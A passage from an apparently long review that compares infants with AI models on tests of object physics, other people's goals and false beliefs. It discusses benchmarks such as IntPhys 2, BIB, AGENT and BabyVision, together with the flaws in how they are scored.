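They did not retest the original V-JEPA, so nobody knows how much of its 98 per cent came from the join, though the falls in the table suggest it could be a lot. Garrido's untrained networks could not have exposed the problem, because they reveal only cues that a network picks up without training. A model that has learned to predict a steady background may react to a change of grain that an untrained one misses. The 128-hour result and the finding that V-JEPA equalled or beat human volunteers have the same weakness, since both rest on IntPhys scores. The volunteers were unlikely to have used the join themselves, because people can hardly see a change of one grey level.

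After the repair, V-JEPA 2 still got 83 per cent right on continuity and 72 per cent on object permanence, where guessing would give 50, but it was near chance on whether objects keep their shape. The flaw does not affect GRASP or InfLevel. Models of this kind seem to learn some regularities about objects from video alone, but much less reliably than the figure of 98 per cent suggested.

### IntPhys 2 and the newest scores

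High scores on IntPhys had prompted a harder version even before anyone reported the flaw. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) has 1,416 clips with realistic lighting, shadows and textures. In every clip something goes out of view, either because an object blocks it or because the camera turns away and comes back. The clips again come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either continues straight or swerves. Continuing straight is physically possible only without the brick, and swerving only with it.

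Three volunteers watched each clip and rated its plausibility from 1 to 4, after a warm-up of ten clips in which everything behaved normally. Their majority verdict was right 96.4 per cent of the time on the main set. The best model, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent, and the best vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6 per cent. These figures overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The original V-JEPA, which had scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, scored 53.8 per cent.

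The newest scores are much higher, but they come from vision-language models. Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote 77.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Google's Gemini-4 Argon. The figures come from a public dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that tests the models itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. About half of the gap between the best model and people has closed since 2025. Video world models have not improved over the same period. All those that Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing, even though they only had to choose between two matched clips, which is easier than judging clips one at a time, as the vision-language models did.

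This reverses the order that Garrido and colleagues found early in 2025, when predicting representations seemed to be the way to learn physics and vision-language models scored at about chance. It also makes the scores harder to relate to infants, because GPT-6 Astra answers in words and has learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about physics. Its score of 77 per cent shows that it can often tell an impossible event from a possible one, but is little evidence of what a system can learn by watching.

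Video models may encode more physics than their surprise scores show. Researchers can check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations of clips labelled "possible" or "impossible". With probes, all the models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) classified between about 55 and 68 per cent of IntPhys 2 clips correctly. That is better than chance, but probes need training on labelled examples of impossible events, which babies don't get.

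### When prediction error is not surprise

As with a baby's longer look, a larger error on the impossible clip is only evidence of an expectation if the impossibility caused it.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests this with a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a platform with an opening beneath the ball. The ball then either stops at the level of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the solid platform, and falling further is possible only through the opening.

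V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether there was an opening or a solid platform underneath. A researcher who tested only the opening would have reported that the model understood gravity. With the solid platform, however, the model predicted a ball passing through the surface better than it predicted a ball landing on it. The sets of four in IntPhys are designed to catch this kind of mistake.

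Hristov and colleagues also tested whether the error could work as an alarm, such as a robot might use to detect that something was wrong. They chose a cut-off using one group of clips and applied it to new ones. The alarm went off for about 69 per cent of the normal clips, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. The systems in DARPA's programme also too often classified normal scenes as implausible. Elsewhere in the study, shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error, although the physics had not changed.

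Looking at where an error occurs can also help show what is causing it. The usual score is the average error over the whole picture, and a vanishing cube may take up only a small part of that picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible and calculated a second score from those alone, a method they call localised scoring.

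The two scores can contradict each other. For one pair, the local score was +0.0691 and the global score was −0.0169. The model predicted the impossible clip worse than the possible one where the impossible event happened, but small errors elsewhere in the picture outweighed this. For another pair, the global score was slightly positive, which is a pass by the usual standard, but the local score was −0.0318. The model's correct answer came from the background, because it predicted the impossible clip better in the area where the impossible event happened.

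Xu and Cai counted how often this happened for one model on 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a set of clips released with PLATO:

| | Right by local score | Wrong by local score |
|---|---|---|
| **Right by global score** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong by global score** | 24 | 60 |

The scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7 per cent). The model got 66 pairs right by the usual score, but 19 of those were right for the wrong reason.

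These numbers need some care, however, because they come from early in the model's training, when it got only 66 of 150 pairs right by one score and 71 by the other, both below half. The two scores will often disagree when a model is more or less guessing. By the end of training they agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, the same as before training began, and the model was still close to chance. Models that seemed to succeed give better evidence. One got about 80 per cent of the continuity pairs right by the global score but only 54 per cent by the local one, so most of what looked like knowledge of continuity came from somewhere other than the object. On the same clips, the original V-JEPA got about 68 per cent right by the global score and 73 per cent by the local one.

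Localised scoring can give the possible clip a larger error than the impossible one, even when a model has sensible expectations, because moving things are harder to predict. An object may move through the marked patches in the possible clip but be missing from the impossible clip, where the patches stay still. Xu and Cai suggest that this explains some of the negative local scores, but they have not tested it.

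### Learning from what children see

None of the high-scoring models learned from anything like a baby's experience. Two video collections come closer to that experience. For SAYCam, three children wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, which produced 472 hours of video. BabyView, a newer collection, has about 868 hours from children aged 6 to 36 months.

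Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, along with three other models:

| Model | Training video | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE (predicts pixels) | SAYCam, 472 hours | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |

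They conclude that changing the amount and type of video may not be enough, and that models may also need to act on the world. That could well be right, but this experiment can't show it. With 506 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 46 and 54 per cent, so the differences in the table may all be due to chance. If a model trained on more than a million hours of video fails a test, the failure of a model trained on 472 hours is very little evidence about the value of children's video. Comparing the models on an easier test, which at least one of them clearly passes, would be more informative.

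Xu and Cai's model, the one with the 150 pairs, was trained on BabyView. After training, it still scored near 50 per cent on Physical Concepts, while two of its IntPhys scores rose from about 50 per cent to the mid-50s. Its training was also much shorter than that of competing models. It processed about 2.7 million short clips, counting repeats, while the original V-JEPA processed about 276 million.

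The cameras also miss most of the information available to a baby. They record no touch and nothing of the baby's own effort in reaching or turning, and Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is a small fraction of what children see. SAYCam and BabyView both start at 6 months, but the babies in the drawbridge experiment were already looking longer at the impossible event at 5 months, so the videos don't include whatever those babies had learned from. The dispute between core knowledge and constructivism is mostly about the first few months of life, and a model trained on either collection gets no data from that period.

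### The same score with different mistakes

A machine could do as well as people without solving the task the way they do. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, found a case of this using Physion, a benchmark that tests predictions instead of measuring surprise. A viewer sees about a second and a half of a scene, such as a row of dominoes starting to fall, and has to say whether two marked objects will touch. Around 100 adults had judged each of the 1,200 clips. To get answers from V-JEPA 2, the researchers trained probes on other Physion clips.

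V-JEPA 2 was right 73.2 per cent of the time and the adults 74.2 per cent. But the model's majority answer differed from the adults' on 26.4 per cent of the clips. When Li and colleagues split the adults randomly into two halves, the halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8 per cent.

Two judges who are each right about 74 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would disagree on roughly 39 per cent of clips. V-JEPA 2 and the adults fall somewhere between that level of disagreement and full agreement, because some of the same clips are hard for both, but far from all of them. The model did better than the adults by almost 12 percentage points on scenes where objects link together, and worse by more than 10 points on dominoes.

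Li and colleagues think that the model relies on the layout of a scene, while people mentally simulate what happens next. This fits well with the finding that the model and the adults disagreed on only 10.5 per cent of the few clips where the objects were already touching when the video stopped, so no prediction was needed. But the researchers call their evidence correlational, and the probes may have learned shortcuts that V-JEPA 2 itself does not use. The study also compared the model with adults. Testing whether a model makes the same mistakes as infants would require infants' results for each clip, which looking times can hardly provide because they are reliable only for groups.

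### Looking for a hidden object

The tests described so far only require a model to watch. A surprise score, measured after the ending appears, shows that the model's prediction fitted one ending better than another. Finding a hidden object also requires the searcher to act on an expectation while the object is still out of sight. Babies pass looking-time tests months before they will search for an object under a cloth.

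The Animal-AI environment makes this kind of test possible for machines. It is a simulated arena where an agent moves around and collects food, seeing only what is in front of it. Many of the tasks come from experiments on animals. In a typical object-permanence task, food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to go and get it.

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave a selection of these tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10, who played them as a computer game, and to 30 AI agents from a 2019 competition. The children and the agents did about equally well at simple navigation, but the agents did much worse when the food was out of sight or when they had to take a detour to reach it.

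Search tests can mislead too. An agent that always heads for where it last saw food will often find it without keeping track of anything. An agent that fails may have lost track of the food, or may just be bad at steering round walls. O-PIAAGETS, a set of object-permanence tests built in the Animal-AI environment, includes control tasks to separate these explanations. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used tests of this kind on children and on two agents that learn by trial and error. One agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model and practises inside it, so it makes the kind of predictions that a surprise score measures. The children did well throughout, while the agents passed some tasks and failed others, and only the children's pattern of results pointed to a robust grasp of object permanence.

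Those agents are old by the standards of late 2026, but tracking something out of sight is still hard for current models. In 3-Cups, one of the new tests by Villar-Corrales and colleagues, a ball is under one of several cups. The model first sees and hears examples that pair each movement of the cups with a sound. Then it hears only the sounds and has to pick the picture that shows where everything ends up. People got 84 per cent right. Gemini-4 Argon got 51 per cent, and no model beat chance. The models may have lost track of the ball, or they may not have learned which sound goes with which movement. The researchers suspect the second explanation, at least for their own model, because it could still use a scene it had last seen 48 seconds earlier.

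## Comparing infants and machines on other people's goals

Predicting where a person will go depends largely on knowing what the person wants, whereas a ball's path can be predicted from its position and motion.

Psychologists think that by around their first birthday, infants expect people's actions to have goals, and expect the goal to usually be an object rather than a place, as in Woodward's experiment with the bear and the ball. Infants also seem to treat a preference as belonging to one person. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 study in which 9- and 13-month-olds looked longer when someone reached for a toy she had earlier passed over, but not when a different person had made the earlier reaches.

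Infants also expect people to take the easy route to a goal. In a 1995 experiment, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a big circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across.

None of this requires infants to understand beliefs. If a person can see everything in the room, an observer can predict what she will do from what she wants and where things are. The chocolate story is different because the boy did not see his mother move it. Evidence that infants understand goals is much stronger than evidence that they understand false beliefs, and the original benchmark covers only goals.

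### Shapes in a grid

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), partly funded by DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, turns these experiments into short silent cartoons. The viewer looks down on a grid world, a small arena of square cells. The agent, a coloured shape with no eyes or limbs, moves among walls and other shapes. Eight familiarisation videos show how the agent behaves, and then the test video ends in one of two ways.

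| Task | Familiarisation | Unexpected ending | Expected ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | Objects swap; agent goes to the other object, in the old place | Agent goes to its usual object, in the new place |
| Multi-agent | Agent picks the same object wherever it is | Same agent picks the other object | A new agent picks the other object |
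| Inaccessible goal | Agent picks the same object wherever it is | Agent picks the other object, though it could reach either | Agent picks the other object because walls enclose the usual one |
| Efficient agent | Agent goes round walls to an object | Walls go or change; agent takes the old, longer path | Agent takes the shortest path |
| Inefficient agent | Agent takes the same detours with no walls in the way | Agent takes another detour | Agent takes the shortest path |
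| Instrumental action | Agent fetches a key to remove a barrier round the object | Barrier no longer blocks the object; agent fetches the key anyway | Agent goes straight to the object |

In most tasks, as with the drawbridge, the unexpected ending looks more like the familiarisation videos than the expected one does.

Take the goal-directed task. Suppose the agent starts at the bottom of the grid and goes to a blue square at the top left eight times, ignoring a red triangle at the top right. In the test, the square and triangle have swapped places. A model sees three frames a second and predicts the agent's next move, which we can write as a step sideways and a step up:

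1. **First frame.** The agent has not moved. A model that has learned the preference predicts a step towards the square, up and to the right: (+1, +1).
2. **Second frame.** In the expected video, the agent moves (+1, +1), so the error is 0. In the unexpected video, it moves (−1, +1). The sideways prediction is off by 2 and the upward one by 0, which gives an average squared error of (4 + 0) / 2 = 2.
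3. **Later frames.** The agent continues towards one of the objects, and the model predicts each further step. Its errors on the unexpected video may shrink as the direction becomes obvious.
4. **Score.** The largest error on any frame counts as the model's surprise. Here it is 2 for the unexpected video and 0 for the expected one, so the model passes.

A model that had learned "it goes to the top left" would fail every time. One that always predicted a move to the nearer object would be right about half the time.

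Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks and found both mistakes. One of them, BC-MLP, ignores the order of the familiarisation frames. It passed on only 26 per cent of pairs, so it usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two, which process the frames in order, scored about 48 per cent and tended to predict a move to the nearer object. All three had first trained on thousands of simpler cartoons in which agents consistently chose the same object. But the two objects in those cartoons were right beside the agent, and the networks did not generalise to longer journeys.

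### What the 11-month-olds did

No infant had taken BIB when Gandhi and colleagues published it. After preregistering the design and analysis, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave it to 58 babies aged about 11 months. The babies watched at home over Zoom while their parents kept their eyes closed. Thirty-two babies completed all six tasks and the others completed some, for a total of 288 sessions. The researchers then ran the same three kinds of network on the videos the babies had seen.

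| Task | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Looked longer at the unexpected ending (p = 0.049) | BC-MLP expected a return to the old place; the others had no clear expectation |
| Multi-agent | No clear difference (p = 0.071), but leaned towards the "expected" ending | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | No difference (p = 0.891) | The video-predicting network was more surprised when the usual object was within reach |
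| Efficient agent | Looked longer at the unexpected ending (p = 0.008) | More surprised by the unexpected ending, and more strongly than infants |
| Inefficient agent | No clear difference (p = 0.119) | Did not expect the agent to become efficient |
| Instrumental action | No difference (p = 0.853) | More surprised by the needless trip to the key, but only when the barrier was absent or out of the way |

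The infants therefore passed two of the six tasks. Their result on the goal-directed task is barely significant, but an earlier experiment with 24 sessions found the same thing (p = 0.040), so it is probably real. Across all six tasks combined, the infants did not reliably look longer at the unexpected endings.

Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for the failures. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appears only in the expected ending, and the babies may have stared at it simply because it was new. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls change between familiarisation and test, so the babies may have thought they were looking at a different place. The key was a kind of tool the babies had never handled. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody had tested them on these cartoons. Age might also matter, since one of the studies behind the inaccessible-goal task used 16-month-olds.

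The inefficient agent causes a bigger problem. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to be efficient in a new setting, partly because the infants' responses to the two kinds of agent did not differ reliably (p = 0.484). Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially when the infants showed no clear surprise at the inefficient agent. The conclusion also conflicts with BIB's original 2021 scoring, which was based on earlier infant studies and counts a model as correct if it shows more surprise at a detour when the agent was previously efficient. A model with a perfect score on this task would therefore not match the infants who were tested.

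In an unplanned analysis, Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants'. The distances were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492, where zero would be a perfect match. A hypothetical model that never showed surprise scored 0.143, closer than any of the networks. This reflects poorly on the networks, but it also shows how weak the infants' own preferences were. The best evidence of a gap between infants and these networks comes from the goal-directed task, where the infants expected the agent to go to the object and none of the networks predicted this.

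### Planning in reverse

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) built a second benchmark, *AGENT*, at about the same time, also with DARPA money. It uses three-dimensional scenes with ramps, platforms and gaps in the floor. Two of its four scenarios cover preferences and efficiency, as BIB does. In the third, the agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to show whether an obstacle explains the jump. In the fourth, the agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to get one object but not to get another, and the model has to predict which object the agent will choose when both are available. Ten-month-olds passed an experiment of this kind in 2017.

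AGENT has no infant scores of its own. Adults rated how surprising the videos were, and individual raters scored the surprising video higher than the expected one about 91 per cent of the time.

Shu and colleagues compared two models. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns from examples to predict an agent's path. The other, BIPaCK, uses Bayesian inverse planning. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do, while inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out the goal. BIPaCK takes these steps:

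1. It rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator from the positions and sizes of everything in it.
2. It guesses how much the agent values each object and how much effort costs the agent.
3. It plans the path that would give an agent with those values the most reward after subtracting the cost of getting there.
4. It compares this path with the one the agent took in the familiarisation video, and gives more weight to guesses that produced a close match.
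5. It plans again for the test scene. The further the agent's actual path is from the planned ones, the higher the surprise.

The difference between the models was largest when the test included something missing from training:

| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 86% | 96% |
| One type of trial left out | 63% | 94% |
| One whole scenario left out | 74% | 94% |

In one type of trial, the surprising video shows the agent passing through a wall. When Shu and colleagues left these trials out of training, ToMnet-G got only 5 per cent of them right, so it nearly always rated going through the wall as less surprising than the proper route. BIPaCK got all of them right. But both models received exact information about the scene in these tests, which made the task much easier for BIPaCK than if it had to work out the scene from the video.

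### Why built-in goals work so well

With some additions, Shu and colleagues' approach also solves BIB. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes HBToM, a model that keeps a running estimate of each agent's preferences and efficiency. It scored between 96 and 99.7 per cent on BIB's five main groups of tasks.

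A simplified example shows where these scores come from. Suppose the model starts with no idea whether an agent prefers blue or red, as if it had already seen the agent choose each of them once. After eight trips to blue, its estimate that the agent will choose blue again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. One of its measures of surprise is how far its estimate of the agent's current goal has to move during the test video:

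| Test video | Chance of red before | Chance of red after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent goes to blue | 0.1 | about 0 | 0.1 |
| Same agent goes to red | 0.1 | about 1 | 0.9 |
| New agent goes to red | 0.5 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| Same agent goes to red; walls enclose blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row works because the model removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals before it starts. These four lines are enough to solve the goal-directed, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks.

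The model treats efficiency in a similar way. An agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is that of reaching the goal through that action and β measures how efficient the agent is. If β is 0, the agent moves at random. If β is 1 and the cost of a detour is two steps higher than that of the direct route, the agent is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to start on the direct route. A few straight journeys raise the estimate of β, which makes a later detour surprising.

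The model does well because its assumptions are almost the same as the ones BIB tests. It has built-in assumptions that agents have preferences, that preferences differ between agents, and that keys open locks. Its designers and BIB's drew on the same research about infants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave the model direct access to the contents of each scene and tuned its final scoring on artificial examples. In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) declined to compare their network with it, citing these strong assumptions and the similarity of the artificial examples to the test.

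Whether these results are "infant-level" depends on what the phrase means. HBToM's responses match what infants are supposed to expect, but 11-month-olds did not clearly show those expectations on four of the six tasks, so its near-perfect score does not match infants' performance. It generalises well across grid worlds, but somebody would have to describe a kitchen to it before it could infer anything about people in one. A baby recognises the shapes as agents without being told what each shape represents. If "infant-level" means learning from a baby's experience, HBToM does not qualify, because it did not learn that agents have goals.

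That last point is a weakness only for someone who wants to know how such knowledge could be learned. If Spelke is right about core knowledge, babies also start out with an idea of agents who spend effort to reach goals, and building that idea into a machine is a fair way to copy them.

### Do infants plan in reverse?

Inverse planning is also a theory about infants. Woo and colleagues use a simple version of it to explain how three-month-olds work out what a person wants. The theory's main attraction is that a single idea, that people seek rewards and avoid costs, explains why babies expect direct routes, infer a hidden obstacle from an odd jump, and think someone who climbs a higher wall for a toy must like it more. Results from adults also give the theory some support. Across AGENT's types of trial, BIPaCK's accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.55, compared with 0.23 for ToMnet-G.

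BIB's infant results do not fit the theory well, though. Moving the walls changes the effort needed to reach an object but not the agent's preference, so an inverse planner should do well on the inaccessible-goal task. The babies showed no sign of carrying the preference over. Perhaps they do reason from effort and reward but treat a rearranged room as a new place, where the old preference may not apply. Or perhaps they have narrower expectations that they learned one at a time, partly from their own reaching and grasping, as Woodward has proposed. A model that gets every task right cannot help decide between these explanations, because it does not reproduce the babies' failures.

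### Later models

The networks of 2021 are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer networks did better on BIB, but unevenly. Bortoletto and colleagues' IRENE receives a map of the shapes in each frame. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that receives only the pixels.

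| BIB task | Best 2021 network | IRENE (2023) | Transformer (2024) | HBToM (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 48% | 49% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Multi-agent | 50% | 75% | 50% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 81% | 86% | 79% | 99.7% |
| Efficient vs inefficient agent | 73% | 86% | 80% | 97% |
| Key needed only if barrier blocks | 63% | 84% | 21% | 99.7% |

Bortoletto and colleagues say that IRENE can tie preferences to particular agents, but this is hard to reconcile with its score on the goal-directed task, where it could not tell which object an agent preferred. The tasks do differ, since objects move during familiarisation only in the multi-agent one. But a version of IRENE with information only about neighbouring shapes scored 98 per cent on the multi-agent task, while its score on one of the shortest-path tests fell from 98 to 32 per cent. A network that understood agents better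 would probably not improve on one task and do so much worse on the other.

The transformer's 21 per cent has a clearer cause. It predicted that the barrier would fade after a certain time, whether or not the key had reached the lock.

Li, Yasuda and colleagues also added eight new tasks, including two about beliefs. In these, an agent looks for an object in one of two rooms, and another agent moves the object to the other room. The first agent should go to the new room if it saw the move and to the old one if it did not. The transformer was right 97.5 per cent of the time when the agent had seen the move and 2.4 per cent of the time when it had not. It almost always predicted that the agent would go to where the object really was, which is the mistake three-year-olds make about the chocolate. It may also not have learned that walls block an agent's view.

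Newer inverse planners use a language model for some of the work that programmers used to do by hand. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), the planner tracks an agent's beliefs as well as its goals, and can use a language model to estimate how likely each action would be. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested a similar combination on 300 scenarios about someone searching an apartment and found it more accurate overall than GPT-4 alone. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that two such systems, BIP-ALM and LIMP, still assume that goals and beliefs are about where objects are in a home, while a third, AutoToM, selects the relevant variables itself.

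Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models tests of this kind in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, using cartoons like AGENT's alongside ambiguous real-world scenes. The models did well at understanding intentions but worse at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, and they found that larger models were no better at this second task. The results on intentions were much better than the near-chance scores on BIB's goal-directed task three years earlier, but the two are not directly comparable, because the vision-language models had learned from text full of people explaining what they want.

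## Testing pre-verbal abilities through words

Researchers can measure a video model's prediction error, but they usually have to ask a chat model what it expects of objects or people, because it takes in text or pictures and writes an answer. Babies show such expectations before they can speak. Testing for them in words adds difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, so a model may answer wrongly for reasons other than lacking that ability.

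Suppose a picture shows three children, three kites and a tangle of strings, and a model is asked which kite belongs to the girl in red. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model failed at seeing, reasoning or putting the answer into words. It may have failed to capture the strings when it turned the picture into numbers, switched from one string to another at a crossing, or followed the correct string but written "left" instead of "right".

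### Task demands

Task demands are what a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as following instructions. They can mask that ability, as the two-step action may in Piaget's hidden-toy test.

*Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) showed that task demands affect language models too. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical. A less demanding method is to check whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one. On grammar and three other kinds of task, models scored better with the less demanding method, and the difference was largest for small models. A small model can therefore seem to lack knowledge when it actually has trouble with the way it is being tested.

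A model can also answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested, if the question resembles something in its training text. Psychologists have described their classic experiments in thousands of articles and textbooks, usually with the correct answer.

In *Comparing Machines and Children*, an early example of this approach, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) turned classic developmental experiments into written questions for LaMDA, a text-only Google language model. LaMDA's answers resembled children's on questions about social understanding, but were very different on questions about objects and actions, theory of mind (understanding what other people believe and want), and especially cause and effect. Kosoy and colleagues suggested that children may learn about the areas where the answers differed by exploring the world, and that patterns in language may not be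 enough. But one model's failures are weak evidence about what models can learn from text, since a larger model may learn more from similar text.

### The transparent bag

The best-known dispute about wording concerns false-belief stories. In one common type, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and reads the label. The question is what she thinks is in the bag, and the right answer is "chocolate".

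Early in 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved about 90 per cent of false-belief stories. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) made small changes to the stories. When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would think it held chocolate. Ullman argued that a failure like this should count for more than a high average score, because it suggests that the model was completing a familiar story.

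Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), set a much stricter test of 40 new tasks. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three near-copies in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. The same GPT-3.5 model now passed 20 per cent, so most of its earlier success was not evidence that it could tell false beliefs from true ones. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies. If GPT-4's errors were independent of one another, it answered about 96 per cent of single scenarios correctly, since 0.965⁸ is about 0.75. The children in those studies heard different stories, so the age is only a rough guide.

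The transparent bag task also tests more than an understanding of belief. To pass, a model has to infer that people can see through clear plastic and that what Sam sees will outweigh the label. A model could fail to make these inferences and still have a reasonable grasp of belief. Ullman's result shows that GPT-3.5's success was fragile, but not exactly what was missing.

Later work found that task demands can lower or raise a model's score. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and other models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and hints, but did badly on faux pas, stories in which someone gives offence without knowing the facts. For instance, a woman might call a friend's curtains horrible, unaware that the friend has just bought them. When asked whether the speaker knew that the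 curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not give enough information. When asked which was more likely, it chose correctly, so it could evidently make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2, a weaker model, seemed to outperform people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it was biased towards answering that the speaker did not know.

### Early abilities and late ones

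False-belief stories are verbal tests for children too, but *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used verbal questions to test much earlier abilities. Its benchmark, CoreCognition, consists of questions about pictures and videos. It covers 12 abilities, from object permanence and continuity, which infants show, to tool use and mechanical reasoning, which develop over years. The team tested 230 vision-language models, each with 11 wordings of the instructions.

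In children, the early abilities seem to support the later ones. The models, however, did worse on the early abilities than on the late ones. Larger models were clearly better at the late abilities but only slightly better, or no better, at the early ones.

This might be because people write a great deal about tools and intentions but very little about how a cup continues to exist behind a cereal box. Another possible explanation is that questions about an object's continuity usually depend on exactly where something was in the picture, while questions about a tool can often be answered from just the names of the things in it.

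Li, Gao and colleagues also used a method called concept hacking, which follows the same logic as the transparent bag. They changed the one detail that decides the answer and left the rest of the scene alone. In an invented example, somebody pours all the water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one. The amount of water stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer. If the person visibly spills half of it on the way, a model that has learned to answer "the amount stays the same" will be wrong. The team found that larger models tended to rely more on such shortcuts, with little sign of progress towards getting both versions right.

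These models date from 2025 or earlier, and chat models have since become much better at spotting impossible events in IntPhys 2. The method is still useful because researchers can't use a model's score on familiar questions alone to distinguish the two ways of being right.

### BabyVision

The most widely used test of this kind is BabyVision, which Chen, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Baby Vision* in January 2026. Its 388 questions, each about one picture, fall into 22 types. The tasks include spotting small differences between shapes, following a tangled line to its end, finding the way through a maze, counting the blocks in a stack, and identifying the next item in a visual pattern. The team discarded pictures that needed much reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts independently checked each question.

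The best of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7 per cent right, ahead of GPT-5.2 on 34.4 per cent. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 per cent. The gap varied greatly from one type of puzzle to another:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find two identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Connect the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
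| Follow curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| Match a cube to its unfolded form | 77.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Chen and colleagues had thin evidence for their conclusion that models consistently fail at tasks that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly. They tested 80 children from one school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children had a 45-minute lesson to answer only 20 of the test's questions. On those questions, most models scored below the average three-year-old, but Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

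BabyVision uses visual puzzles that need little knowledge, but they have little to do with babies, and only some of the skills they require are pre-verbal. The first examples came partly from textbooks for children under 12, and even graduates got more than a fifth of the cube puzzles wrong. The questions average 26 words, so someone presumably read them aloud to the youngest children. The paper's abstract compares Gemini's score of 49.7 per cent with that of six-year-olds, although Gemini's score covers all 388 questions and no child answered more than 20.

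### Does putting pictures into words cause the failures?

Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalisation bottleneck". They argue that models translate a picture into language-like representations before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, tangled lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A child would trace a line with a finger. Gemini describes the line's path in words, as going left, down and along the bottom, but switches to another line at a crossing and ends at the wrong bin.

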